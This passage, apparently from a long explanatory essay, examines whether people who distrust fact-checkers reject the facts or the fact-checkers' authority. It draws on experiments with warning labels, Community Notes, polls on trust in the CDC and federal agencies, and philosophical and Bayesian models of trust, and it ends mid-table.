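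Evidence from real platforms is ambiguous in the same way. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta's figure that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. They may believe the warning or fear embarrassment, and some would have changed their minds if sharing had taken any extra click. The figure comes without a comparison group that saw a neutral message, so readers cannot separate these reasons.

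Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and oblige them. In *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants and found little of this behaviour, even when they offered some people 25 cents to give the answer that fitted the hypothesis. Gaurav Sood, quoted in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), thinks this is because participants barely notice what a study is about. Telling them raised the share who could identify the hypothesis by at most 25 percentage points, and usually by much less. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), also concludes that such behaviour is likely to have a limited impact.

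This is reassuring for most survey experiments, but a "False" label followed by a question about accuracy makes the expected answer unusually obvious. If everyone shades their answer a little to be agreeable, that accounts for a larger share of a 12.9% effect than of a 27.6% one. The best evidence against this explanation is that Trump's supporters called the researchers' article unfair, which people trying to please the researchers would be unlikely to do.

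The distrust people report may be partly for show, but if it were only that, it should not have predicted who chose to see labels and how much labels changed people's beliefs, as it did. Republican politicians attack fact-checkers, so their voters may tell pollsters that they distrust fact-checkers without feeling it strongly. Such expressive responding would explain why the Republicans who know most about the news, and so are likely to know their party's position, report the most distrust.

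Manafort's denial is a separate test of how much leaders matter. The fact-check alone lowered the average crime rating among Trump's supporters by 0.86 points. It lowered the rating by 0.55 points when Manafort's denial followed it, and by 0.52 when he also attacked the FBI. His words may have removed more than a third of the effect, although some of that difference could be chance. Party leaders can probably weaken a verdict, but most of the effect remained even when the campaign's chairman directly contradicted the fact-check.

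### Fact-checks that people never read or soon forget

Everyone in an experiment's treatment group sees the fact-check, but outside experiments, people who distrust fact-checkers can choose not to read them. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied both situations in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, using the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. Graham and Yair had found this belief to be largely sincere.

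In January 2021, Lavigne and colleagues surveyed 3,847 Americans and showed half of them a shortened Associated Press fact-check of five claims by Trump. On four-point scales, the fact-check lowered belief in false statements about fraud by 0.20 and raised belief in true ones by 0.12. These changes were small, but beliefs improved at every level of trust in authoritative sources. So some people who sincerely disputed the facts and distrusted the institutions reporting them still came to hold slightly more accurate beliefs.

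They then examined the web browsing of 1,596 volunteers around the 2020 election. Biden's supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims with evidence, while Trump's supporters saw 3.5. Trump's supporters read about as much news overall, but they read less about fraud, and the outlets they used challenged the claims less often. The browsing data exclude social media and don't show whether people avoided these articles out of distrust or lack of interest. Either way, a fact-check that would have changed someone's mind a little often never reached them. Labels have an advantage here because they appear on the post itself, so readers don't have to look for a correction.

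Even people who accept a correction may not keep believing it. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments that followed a total of 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but the effects had largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders made the effects last significantly longer.

Martel and Rand's participants judged headlines with the labels in front of them, so the results cannot show whether distrustful people forget a verdict sooner than others. If they do, the gap between 27.6% and 12.9% would widen in the following weeks. It could instead narrow if people remember the correction but forget who made it.

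## If the judge is changed, does the objection go away?

Warning labels work less well on people who distrust fact-checkers. If these people object to the fact-checkers and not to the findings, labels from a different judge should work better on them. Researchers have tested this by asking people to rate possible judges and by putting different names on the same label. A rougher test came in 2025, when the federal agencies that publish facts about health and the economy got new leaders.

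### Rating a judge who got it wrong

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans through YouGov in July and August 2023. Participants read descriptions of "juries" that would decide whether posts on a platform such as Facebook should be labeled "harmfully misleading". Some juries were made up of experts and others of laypeople, and all could search for information. The comparison options were a computer algorithm, a coin flip and the head of the social media company.

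Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with each jury's decision. Martel and colleagues took this idea from the political scientist James Gibson, who argues that legitimacy matters most when people object to a decision.

In an ordinary survey, a Republican who says that fact-checkers shouldn't judge posts may object only because he expects them to call true posts false. In that case, his objection is about the facts, and he would accept fact-checkers if he expected to agree with them. When he has to imagine disagreeing with every jury, the disagreement counts against all of them equally. If he still rates one jury above another, the reason must be something else, such as who the jurors are or how they work.

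The method doesn't entirely prevent verdicts from affecting ratings. Someone may forgive a fact-checker one wrong verdict but give a low rating because they expect many more. The researchers also measured legitimacy broadly. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they would be satisfied with the jury handling the decision, that it could be trusted, that it could not be fair and impartial (scored in reverse), that platforms should use it, and that it should be the authority. The legitimacy score was the average of these five answers, so it includes perceived bias. Martel and colleagues also asked whether each jury had the skill to make accurate decisions, but did not analyse the answers, which could help to separate "they are wrong" from "they are biased".

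The table gives the average scores for three-person juries that did not discuss the posts and for the three alternatives to a jury.

| Judge | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Domain experts (such as health professionals for medical claims) | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Laypeople, politically balanced | 3.61 |
| Laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
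| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Fact-checkers scored almost the same as domain experts, and the small difference could be chance. Journalists scored about 0.45 lower, although many fact-checkers are journalists. Platform users, to whom Meta later gave the job, scored one point below fact-checkers. The head of the company (the researchers gave Mark Zuckerberg as an example) scored no higher than a coin flip.

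Participants rated lay juries as more legitimate when they had 30 members instead of three, when jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when jurors discussed the posts. Increasing the size to 3,000 did not raise legitimacy further. With 30 members, the test and discussion, a nationally representative jury scored 4.21 and a politically balanced one 4.15. These scores were about the same as those of domain experts who did not discuss the posts, while experts who did scored about 4.33. When participants had to choose between two juries, they picked these lay juries about as often as the best expert panel, roughly two times in three.

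### What Republicans have against experts

Republicans rated expert juries lower than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for fact-checkers than for domain experts. Republicans still rated both kinds of expert above every basic lay jury. They preferred laypeople to experts only when the lay jury was large, had passed the test and discussed the posts. Democrats preferred the best expert panel to such a jury, and independents rated the two about equally.

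Republicans and Democrats gave lay juries similar scores. Someone who thinks nobody should label posts would presumably rate every jury low. If that view were the main source of Republican complaints, Republicans should have rated lay juries lower than Democrats did, too. They didn't, so most of the partisan difference seems to be about experts in particular.

Republicans also rated lay juries higher when the jurors had to pass the test, so they seem to value knowledge. Martel and colleagues conclude that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise itself, and suggest that Republicans suspect the experts of political bias. If so, many Republicans who say "it is not for them to say" mean that fact-checkers are the wrong people to decide, and might accept the same power if someone else held it.

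This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Expert juries always had three members, so Republicans who preferred 30 laypeople to three experts may have liked the larger number. The test required only a minimum level of knowledge, so a Republican could want jurors to pass it and still think that a career in fact-checking adds nothing. Requiring the test also made no detectable difference to Republicans' ratings of politically balanced juries. No participant saw a panel of fact-checkers with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, which would have been the most informative comparison. If bias is the problem, Republicans should rate that panel well above an ordinary panel of fact-checkers.

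### When there is a real decision to dislike

Martel and colleagues didn't show participants actual posts or decisions, so participants had to imagine a decision they disagreed with. A Republican may have imagined the jury labelling a true post, and a Democrat may have imagined it letting a false one through. People may also be more forgiving of an imaginary mistake than of a label on something they have just shared.

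*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller experiment in which Facebook users saw real posts, each with a randomly chosen decision. The researchers also varied who had supposedly made the decision: paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants again saw the expert panel as more legitimate than the jury or the algorithm. But their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it.

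This suggests that changing the judge will do little to satisfy people who keep disliking the decisions. But it does not show that they dispute facts, because the decisions were about removing posts. Two people can agree on the facts in a post and still disagree about whether it should stay up.

The imaginary juries also had no record. On X, users' notes flag Republicans' posts more often than Democrats', as fact-checkers' ratings do. A Republican who likes the idea of a jury of 30 laypeople might like it less after a year of such results. Courts can survive unpopular rulings because they have built up goodwill over a long time. Pan and colleagues cite *Bush v. Gore*, in which the Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and the court's standing did not measurably fall. A new jury on a social media platform would not have that goodwill.

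### The same label from someone else

Unlike fact-checkers' labels, Community Notes are written by users and give reasons. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested these two differences separately in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw the misleading posts without any fact-check. A second saw them with a flag saying expert fact-checkers had found the post misleading, and a third saw the same flag credited to community fact-checkers. A fourth saw a real note from X that explained what was wrong.

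Participants' trust averaged 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note, on a scale from 0 to 1. People trusted notes more than fact-checkers' labels, but apparently not because users had written the notes, since they trusted users slightly less than experts when neither gave an explanation.

Changing the flag's named source did not help with Trump's supporters either. Each flag raised their ratings of how misleading a post was by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the note raised them by 8.1. The advantage of notes was smallest where fact-checkers most need it, among Trump's supporters judging misleading posts that suited their own side. They trusted a note only 2.3 points more than an expert flag, compared with 6.4 points more for Biden's supporters judging misleading posts that suited theirs.

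No group in Drolsbach and colleagues' study saw an explanation written by experts. The study therefore supports giving reasons more than it supports replacing fact-checkers, who already publish their reasons, though readers often see only a label. The notes tested were also a favourable sample, because X users had already rated each one helpful across political lines.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared bare labels in an experiment with 2,049 users of Facebook and Twitter. On a scale from −1 to 1, labels lowered trust in false posts by 0.12 when they came from fact-checkers, 0.11 when they came from other users and 0.10 when they came from the platform, differences small enough to be chance. Among people who distrusted news organisations, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations for fact-checkers and 0.20 for users, so users' labels worked no better even with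 the people who might have been expected to prefer them. A label credited to an AI tool had a larger effect in this group. Users' labels also didn't reliably make people less willing to share false posts.

Survey answers about labels support the same conclusion. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked 1,003 adults how effective they found labels from different sources. Fact-checkers' labels averaged 4.24 out of 7, the news media's 4.12 and other users' 3.88. Republicans gave lower ratings than Democrats to every source, including users, and ratings differed more by party than by source. The two parties gave lay juries similar scores, but the two findings may not conflict, because the questions differed. A Republican could think that users have the right to label posts and still doubt that their labels are effective.

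### The same agencies under new leaders

In these experiments, the new judge is little more than a name. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the leadership of real institutions changed. According to a press release from AP-NORC (2026), the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. AP-NORC also asked the question in 2020, during Trump's first term.

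| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Republicans' trust has closely followed the party of the president, while independents' trust has hardly moved. Only 9% of Republicans had strong trust ("a great deal" or "quite a bit") in 2026, compared with 8% in 2024, so nearly all of the increase is in the moderate category. Strong trust among Democrats fell from 30% to 12%.

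AP-NORC also asked how much the president's political beliefs influence the information that the federal government provides. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit" rose from 45% to 55%. Republicans as a group saw more presidential influence in the information and also trusted it more. The two increases may have come from different people, but they fit the suspicion that people object to political influence mainly when it comes from the other side. Someone who complains that fact-checkers are biased may want unbiased ones or ones who share his bias.

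### Trust in the CDC and belief in vaccines

If people's factual beliefs depend on a particular judge, those beliefs should change when people stop trusting that judge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, is a good test case because pollsters ask about both the agency and the vaccines. *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a poll of 2,205 adults from March and April 2026. The de Beaumont Foundation reports the vaccine results from their March 2025 poll.

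| | Democrats, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the CDC's health recommendations | 92% | 34% | 63% | 67% |
| Say childhood vaccines are safe for most children | 97% | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| Say they are "very safe" | 80% | 76% | 51% | 46% |

Democrats' trust in the CDC fell by 58 points, but the share who believed vaccines are safe fell by one point. The share who said "very safe" fell by four points among Democrats and five among Republicans, whose trust in the CDC had risen slightly. These small changes could be due to chance, since the 2026 vaccine question went to fewer than 500 people in each party. If beliefs about vaccine safety had followed trust in the CDC, Democrats should have lost far more confidence in vaccines than Republicans did.

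Other polls also show that confidence is holding up. In Research!America's *America Speaks on Vaccines*, 78% of Americans were confident that vaccines are safe, four points more than in 2025. In October, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, still found high confidence across parties in many long-standing childhood vaccines. It also found that about half of parents wrongly believe spacing vaccines out is healthier. Shortly before, Trump had ordered changes that included splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three.

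In 2026, 66% of Democrats did not say they trusted the CDC and 96% said vaccines are safe, so at least 62% were in both groups. They partly resemble the mother who knew that her son had lied but rejected the neighbour's right to scold him. The resemblance is only partial because the CDC had by then cut the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, and Democrats who think the dropped vaccines are needed disagree with the agency on substance. But the CDC still recommended the measles and polio vaccines for all children, so many Democrats agreed with it about those vaccines even though they no longer trusted it.

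Some Republicans accept what the experts say about vaccine safety but don't think it entitles the government to require vaccination. In the same poll, 85% of Republicans called childhood vaccines safe and 35% said parents should be able to send unvaccinated children to school, so at least 20% held both views. This group may be growing. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) reported that Republican support for school requirements was still falling, even though 78% of Republicans thought the benefits of the measles vaccine outweighed its risks.

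Americans' views of the government's new dietary guidelines also suggest that the judge matters apart from the advice. Among Democrats, 89% supported limiting sugar and highly processed food, and 79% supported eating more protein. Only 37% supported the changes to the guidelines overall, compared with 83% of Republicans. Part of the reason may be the advice to have more beef and whole milk, which divided the parties. But 44% of Democrats supported even that, so they liked the overall changes less than any specific advice the pollsters asked about. Some Democrats probably opposed the guidelines because of who had issued them.

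Democrats who gave up on the CDC may not have been doing without a judge, since they could turn to others who were still saying what it used to say. In the Harvard poll, 88% of adults trusted doctors' health recommendations and 79% trusted professional groups such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* describes a March 2026 poll in which 35% had more confidence in the academy's vaccine guidelines than in the CDC's, and 8% had more confidence in the CDC's.

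Most people also formed their opinion of the measles vaccine long before 2025, and trust in a judge may matter more while people are still making up their minds. KFF (2026) found that in January 2026, at least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the measles and polio vaccines are safe for children. For the much newer COVID-19 vaccines, the figure was 79% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans. A new claim that people had heard about only from the CDC would be a stricter test than the childhood vaccines.

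### New leaders or new conduct?

The agencies behaved differently under their new leaders, which may explain some of the seemingly partisan swings in trust. If a new umpire changed the strike zone, fans would have good reason to revise their opinion of the umpiring. A Democrat who trusted the CDC in 2024 but not in 2026 may likewise be applying the same standard to a changed agency.

Many people say that the agency's conduct changed their minds. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, predicted that the reduced vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard about it, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. Among Democrats, 80% said less. In the Harvard poll, 71% of those who opposed reducing the schedule said a major reason was that the change came from fringe science and personal views instead of evidence.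 But people aren't always right about their own reasons, and a Democrat who disliked Kennedy from the start could easily cite the schedule as the reason for their distrust.

The timing of the fall is better evidence, but the polls conflict. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 92% of Democrats still told the Harvard pollsters they trusted the CDC's recommendations. If the change of president had been enough to lower their trust, it should already have dropped. KFF, which asks whether people trust the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, recorded an earlier fall. Democrats' trust went from 88% in September 2023 to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. So 24 of the 33 points were lost before the changes to the schedule began in October 2025. The agencies had made other changes by then, so this doesn't rule out conduct as the cause, but the schedule changes can't account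 for most of the fall.

AP-NORC's 2020 figures allow a comparison between Trump's two terms, though only a rough one, because each party's sample is small and the 2020 poll took place during the pandemic. Republicans' trust in federal agencies was almost identical in both terms, at 48% and 49%, as one would expect if they were responding mainly to the party in charge. Democrats' trust was 15 points lower in 2026 than in 2020, under the same president. About half of their 31-point fall since 2024 therefore returned them to the level of Trump's first term, and the other half needs another explanation, such as what the agencies had done since.

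Having leaders from their own party has not ended Republicans' objections on vaccines. In KFF's January 2026 poll, only 43% of Republicans trusted the CDC for vaccine information, still fewer than among Democrats. The Republican figure was 51% in April 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*, so an early gain had faded. The poll that CIDRAP describes also found a decline in both parties between June 2025 and March 2026, from 81% to 66% among Democrats and from 69% to 63% among Republicans. Republicans' 67% in the Harvard poll may be higher because that question was about health recommendations in general.

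Even in the Harvard poll, Republicans' trust rose by only four points, while trust among all adults fell from 77% to 50%. By September 2026, only 26% of adults rated the CDC excellent or good in a Gallup poll, down from 66% in 2003 (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*).

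## Can trust in a judge and belief in a fact be separated at all?

The most serious objection to separating factual disputes from authority disputes is that most people learn most public facts by trusting someone. If so, a dispute about whom to trust will sooner or later become a dispute about what is true. In *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2023) points out that people know about cities they have never visited and events before their birth from what others tell them, and that even a working scientist has first-hand experience of only a narrow slice of science. Democrats who stopped trusting the CDC could go on believing in vaccines because their doctors still vouched for the vaccines, but someone who distrusted every source on vaccines would have little left to base a belief on.

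### How a claim can discredit the person who makes it

Levy (2017), in *Due deference to denialism*, asks why so many people reject the scientific consensus on climate change and evolution. He cites research by Dan Kahan in which conservatives who knew more science, and who were more reflective, were more likely to reject the consensus. This counts against the obvious explanations, that people who reject it don't know the science or can't reason well. Climate sceptics with high scientific literacy could also say fairly accurately what climate scientists believe.

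Levy's own explanation has five steps.

1. On hard questions, people who argue with one another do much better than people who think alone. About 10% of individuals solve a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, compared with about 70% after a group discussion. Science organises this kind of argument on a large scale and rewards people who overturn accepted findings.
2. Outsiders can't redo the scientists' work, so they can benefit from it only by deferring to them.
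3. Deferring to just anyone would be dangerous. People therefore look for signs of competence, which protect them against fools, and signs of goodwill, which protect them against anyone who might exploit them. Even young children do this.
4. Shared politics or religion is a reasonable sign of goodwill, because people with your values tend to promote the things you value.
5. Once a topic becomes politicised, stating a view on it reveals which side the speaker is on. To many conservatives, a scientist who says that humans are warming the planet sounds like someone on the left, and so like someone who doesn't wish them well.

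The listener then discounts the scientist because of what she said. Levy thinks liberals and conservatives use the same filter, and that it works as it should in both. He calls liberals luckier, not more rational, for ending up deferring to the main body of scientists while conservatives defer to mavericks and commercially backed sceptics.

If Levy is right, a fact-checker who rates a claim "False" thereby loses authority with people who believe the claim. They may object that it is not the fact-checker's place to say, but their objection began as a disagreement about the claim.

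Some of Levy's evidence concerns proposals rather than facts. He cites an experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians judged a peace proposal by which side had supposedly written it, and another in which Americans judged welfare policies by which party supported them. Knowing who wrote a proposal is a fair guide to whom it will benefit. Levy also concedes that the message itself matters. Support for free markets is more strongly associated with rejecting climate science than with rejecting the link between smoking and lung cancer, which suggests that some people dislike the conclusion and not only the people who announce it.

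### The wish to belong

For Levy, a shared political identity matters because it is evidence that the speaker isn't trying to deceive you. De Cruz (2020), in *Believing to belong*, argues that he leaves out people's desire to agree with their group, which makes for smoother relationships and lowers their risk of being thrown out. Because of this desire, she thinks, people may accept testimony that they suspect is wrong.

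Her main evidence is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people in a group which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the group was secretly working with him and sometimes gave an obviously wrong answer. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the others, and most of the rest went along on only some of the 12 trials. In interviews afterwards, they were confident that the majority had picked the wrong line.

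This shows that the wish to belong changes what people say, but it is weaker evidence that the wish changes what they believe. The participants who went along with the group kept their own opinion of the lines, which is the separation that the objection says is impossible. But they could see the lines. The wish to belong may have more influence over beliefs that nothing we can see contradicts, such as beliefs about the average temperature of the planet.

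De Cruz proposes a test to distinguish her view from Levy's. Suppose an expert from the other side seems just as competent and well-meaning as one from the listener's own side. If Levy is right, the listener should believe both equally, even on a heated topic, but if being on the same side matters in itself, the listener should believe the outsider less.

Levy's later papers don't answer De Cruz directly, but they offer another account of the same behaviour. In 2023 he argued that many people who endorse strange political claims don't believe them, but are supporting their side, teasing the pollster or playing a game. If he is right, much of what looks like believing in order to belong is expressive responding. Levy thinks people who really do hold false beliefs reason well from bad information, like a detective who arrests the wrong man because the real criminal planted evidence.

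Then the other philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield accused Levy of recommending uncritical deference. Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replied that people do assess what others tell them, by considering the speaker's competence and motives and the claim's plausibility. He thinks that when people go wrong, it is because their background beliefs about who is reliable are mistaken, and he doesn't think they are to blame for those beliefs.

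This reply turns part of the dispute over authority into a factual one, because whether a judge has been reliable is a question of fact. Some people have good factual grounds for distrusting authorities. Gabriele Contessa's *Science Denial*, on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of the American opioid crisis, in which medical experts vouched for new painkillers, regulators approved them and doctors prescribed them in growing quantities. The communities that suffered most had seen for themselves that those assurances were unreliable.

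### What one verdict does to both beliefs

Arithmetic shows how trust and belief affect each other. Suppose a judge is either reliable, and right 90% of the time, or biased, and says "false" about everything. Let *r* be a listener's credence that he is reliable. If a claim is false, she hears "false" with probability 0.9*r* + (1 − *r*). If it is true, the probability is 0.1*r* + (1 − *r*), because a reliable judge wrongly says "false" one time in ten and a biased judge always says it.

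For a listener who is 90% sure that the judge is reliable, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.19. If she began with even odds on the claim, then after hearing "false" her credence that it is false is

0.91 / (0.91 + 0.19) ≈ 83%.

For a listener who is only 30% sure of the judge, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.73, and the result is

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.73) ≈ 57%.

The two listeners agreed about the claim until they heard the same verdict on it. Now they are 26 points apart, so their dispute about authority has produced a dispute about the facts. But the distrustful listener moved by 7 points, which fits Martel and Rand's finding that warning labels still affect people who distrust fact-checkers, though less than they affect others.

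The influence also runs the other way. Take two listeners who are both 90% sure of the judge, one of whom thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. If the judge is reliable, she expects to hear "false" with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If he is biased, she is certain to hear it. After the verdict, her trust in him is

(0.9 × 0.26) / (0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1) ≈ 70%.

The other listener thinks the claim is only 20% likely to be true. She expects a reliable judge to say "false" with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so her trust becomes

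(0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1) ≈ 87%.

Neither listener has made a mistake. When a claim seems true, a verdict of "false" makes the judge look more biased. The first listener also lowers her estimate of the chance that the claim is true, from 80% to 46%. Trump's supporters reacted in much the same way to the fact-check about crime. They moved towards its conclusion and thought less of its source.

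The effect builds up over several verdicts. Suppose the judge says "false" about three unrelated claims. Before the verdicts, the first listener thought each claim was 80% likely to be true, and the second thought each was 20% likely. The judge then says "false" about a fourth claim, which both listeners thought was 50% likely to be true.

| | Thinks the first three claims are probably true | Thinks they are probably false |
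|---|---|---|
| Trust in the judge at the start | 90% | 90% |
| After one verdict | 70% | 87% |
| After three verdicts | 14% | 78% |
| Credence that the fourth claim is false, after the verdict on it | 53% | 76% |

The two listeners at first disagreed about three claims but not about the judge. By the end they disagree about the judge, and therefore about a fourth claim they had not disputed before. Each kind of dispute contributes to the other, so anyone who meets the listeners at the end will find it hard to tell which came first.

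The example is exaggerated, because few judges call every claim false. A single verdict of "true" would prove that the judge in the example isn't the biased kind, but a partisan fact-checker can rate many claims true as long as they suit his party.

### Disagreeing about many things at once

The listeners in the example started out willing to consider the judge reliable. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that people who disagree about many linked questions can't even do that.

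Elga imagines two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races. They watch a race and disagree about which horse won. Elga argues that each should think the other is just as likely to be right. Suppose instead that one of them was 70% confident in her own judgment whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, she would conclude that she was the better judge, even if nobody had told them the results. That would be absurd, since her only evidence would be that her friend kept disagreeing with her.

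How much you should give way in a disagreement depends on how likely you would have thought the other person was to be right, before you worked through the question yourself. This seems to require people to give up most of their political opinions, because someone equally clever and well-informed always disagrees with them. Elga replies that political opponents usually have no reason to see each other as equally reliable.

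He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. To decide how reliable Beth is on that question, Ann has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion. But she still has opinions about whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and she thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So Ann has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion. If Ann sets aside all the related questions as well, she has too little left to form any definite opinion of Beth's judgment.

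A voter might treat PolitiFact as Ann treats Beth. If he thinks it was wrong about crime, immigration and the 2020 election, he has reason, given those views, to expect it to be wrong about the next claim. Telling him to set his politics aside and assess the fact-checker fairly won't help much if his politics include most of what he knows about its record.

How far this applies depends on how much the two sides disagree. Elga accepts that people who share most of their outlook should give each other's opinions a lot of weight, more than they usually do. Ann and Beth's dispute is moral, but the parties are closer together on factual questions. In Graham's 44 studies, the average gap between them was under a fifth of the scale, so most partisans should have enough common ground to test a fact-checker on claims they don't contest. They may not do so, because people probably remember mainly the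 verdicts that made them angry.

### Small biases and large differences in trust

The economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how people who start with only slightly different biases can end up disagreeing strongly about which sources to trust. In their model, people try to learn the truth about a long series of issues, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. They never observe the truth, so they rely on reports from sources whose reliability they don't know and on their own reasoning, which includes anything they have seen for themselves.

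A source's accuracy, α, is the correlation between its reports and the truth. Its bias, β, is the correlation between its reports and the conservative position, apart from any connection between that position and the truth. A person's own reasoning has an accuracy *a* and a bias *b*, defined in the same way. People judge a source by how well its reports match their own reasoning, and over many issues they find that this correlation is

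*a*α + *b*β.

The crucial assumption is that people believe their own reasoning is unbiased. They take *b* to be zero and attribute the whole correlation to the source's accuracy. Dividing by *a*, they arrive at

trust = α + *b*β / *a*.

Someone with no bias learns the source's true accuracy. For anyone else, the formula for the error divides by *a*, so a small bias has a large effect on a person who can't work out much alone.

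The table shows how much two people would trust a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 and a conservative source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7. One person has a slight conservative bias (*b* = 0.05) and the other an equal liberal bias (*b* = −0.05). The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from the model.

| | Both people's trust in the neutral source | Conservative's trust in the conservative source | Liberal's trust in the conservative source |
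|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning fairly accurate (*a* = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Own reasoning poor (*a* = 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

In the bottom row, the conservative and the liberal have the same tiny bias in opposite directions. The conservative trusts a partisan source more than a neutral one twice as accurate, while the liberal considers the partisan source worthless. If a person's bias were as large as her accuracy, she would fully trust a source that only repeated her side's position.

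When people know which position each party takes, the model also predicts that biased people will see an unbiased source as leaning towards the other side. Some complaints that fact-checkers are biased could therefore come from the bias of the people complaining. In the model, reading sources from both sides can reduce the disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

People can't avoid the problem by ignoring their own reasoning, because they need some standard they trust from the start to learn whom to believe. Allowing for a small bias in themselves doesn't fix it either, since Gentzkow and colleagues found that their main results still hold when people do this.

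This is only a model, and one of its implications fits the survey evidence badly. All else equal, people who reason more accurately should make smaller errors about whom to trust, so better-informed people in the two parties should disagree less. But Martel and Rand found that better-informed Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than other Republicans did, which widens the gap between the parties. This fits the model only if such people are also more biased, or if the fact-checkers are less accurate than Democrats think.

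### Where the two come apart

In each of these arguments, people never find out who was right. Elga's friends don't see the race results, the people in the economists' model never observe the truth, and Levy's layman can't repeat the research. The link between trust and belief weakens when people learn the truth in some other way.

The two listeners in the earlier example were each 90% sure of the judge but disagreed about the claim. If they hear him say "false" and then find out for themselves that the claim is false, both should have the same trust in him, 0.81 / 0.91 ≈ 89%. If they find out that it is true, both should drop to 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%. Their prior beliefs about the claim no longer affect how much they should trust him.

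People can make this kind of check on claims about things they can see or count. A resident who doubts a fact-checker's figure for library closures can visit the libraries, and anyone could compare the photographs of the two inauguration crowds. On harder subjects, an explanation can allow a partial check. De Cruz describes experiments by Michael Ranney and Dav Clark in which people watched short videos about how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Most participants, including a majority of the most conservative, became more convinced that global warming was happening. They had to take the physics on trust, but they could judge for themselves whether the steps in the explanation made sense.

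Research on election fraud also suggests that explanations can change beliefs for longer than endorsements do. In a 2022 study, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2023) found that explaining the procedures that protect elections reduced false beliefs about fraud for longer than corrections that relied on the source's credibility. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in the United States and Brazil. According to Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil*, explaining the safeguards again did more for American voters' confidence over time. It worked about equally well with or without a warning that people would hear false claims, so the information itself seems to have persuaded them. But readers still have to believe that officials follow the procedures.

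A listener can also believe a claim without trusting the speaker if the speaker would rather it weren't true. In the example with the biased judge, a listener with only 30% trust in him went from 50% to 57% confidence that the claim was false when he said "false". If he had said "true", which a biased judge never does, she would have become 90% confident that it was true, so she could have accepted that verdict while still distrusting him in general.

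Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested the idea on the rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels". In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults and asked whether the law required elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials. Some people read only the rumour, while others also read a correction citing the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Two further groups read the correction followed by a quotation from either Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator, or Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman. Both men had worked on the provisions behind the rumour. The table gives the results for people who passed two attention checks.

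| What people read | Rejected the rumour |
|---|---|
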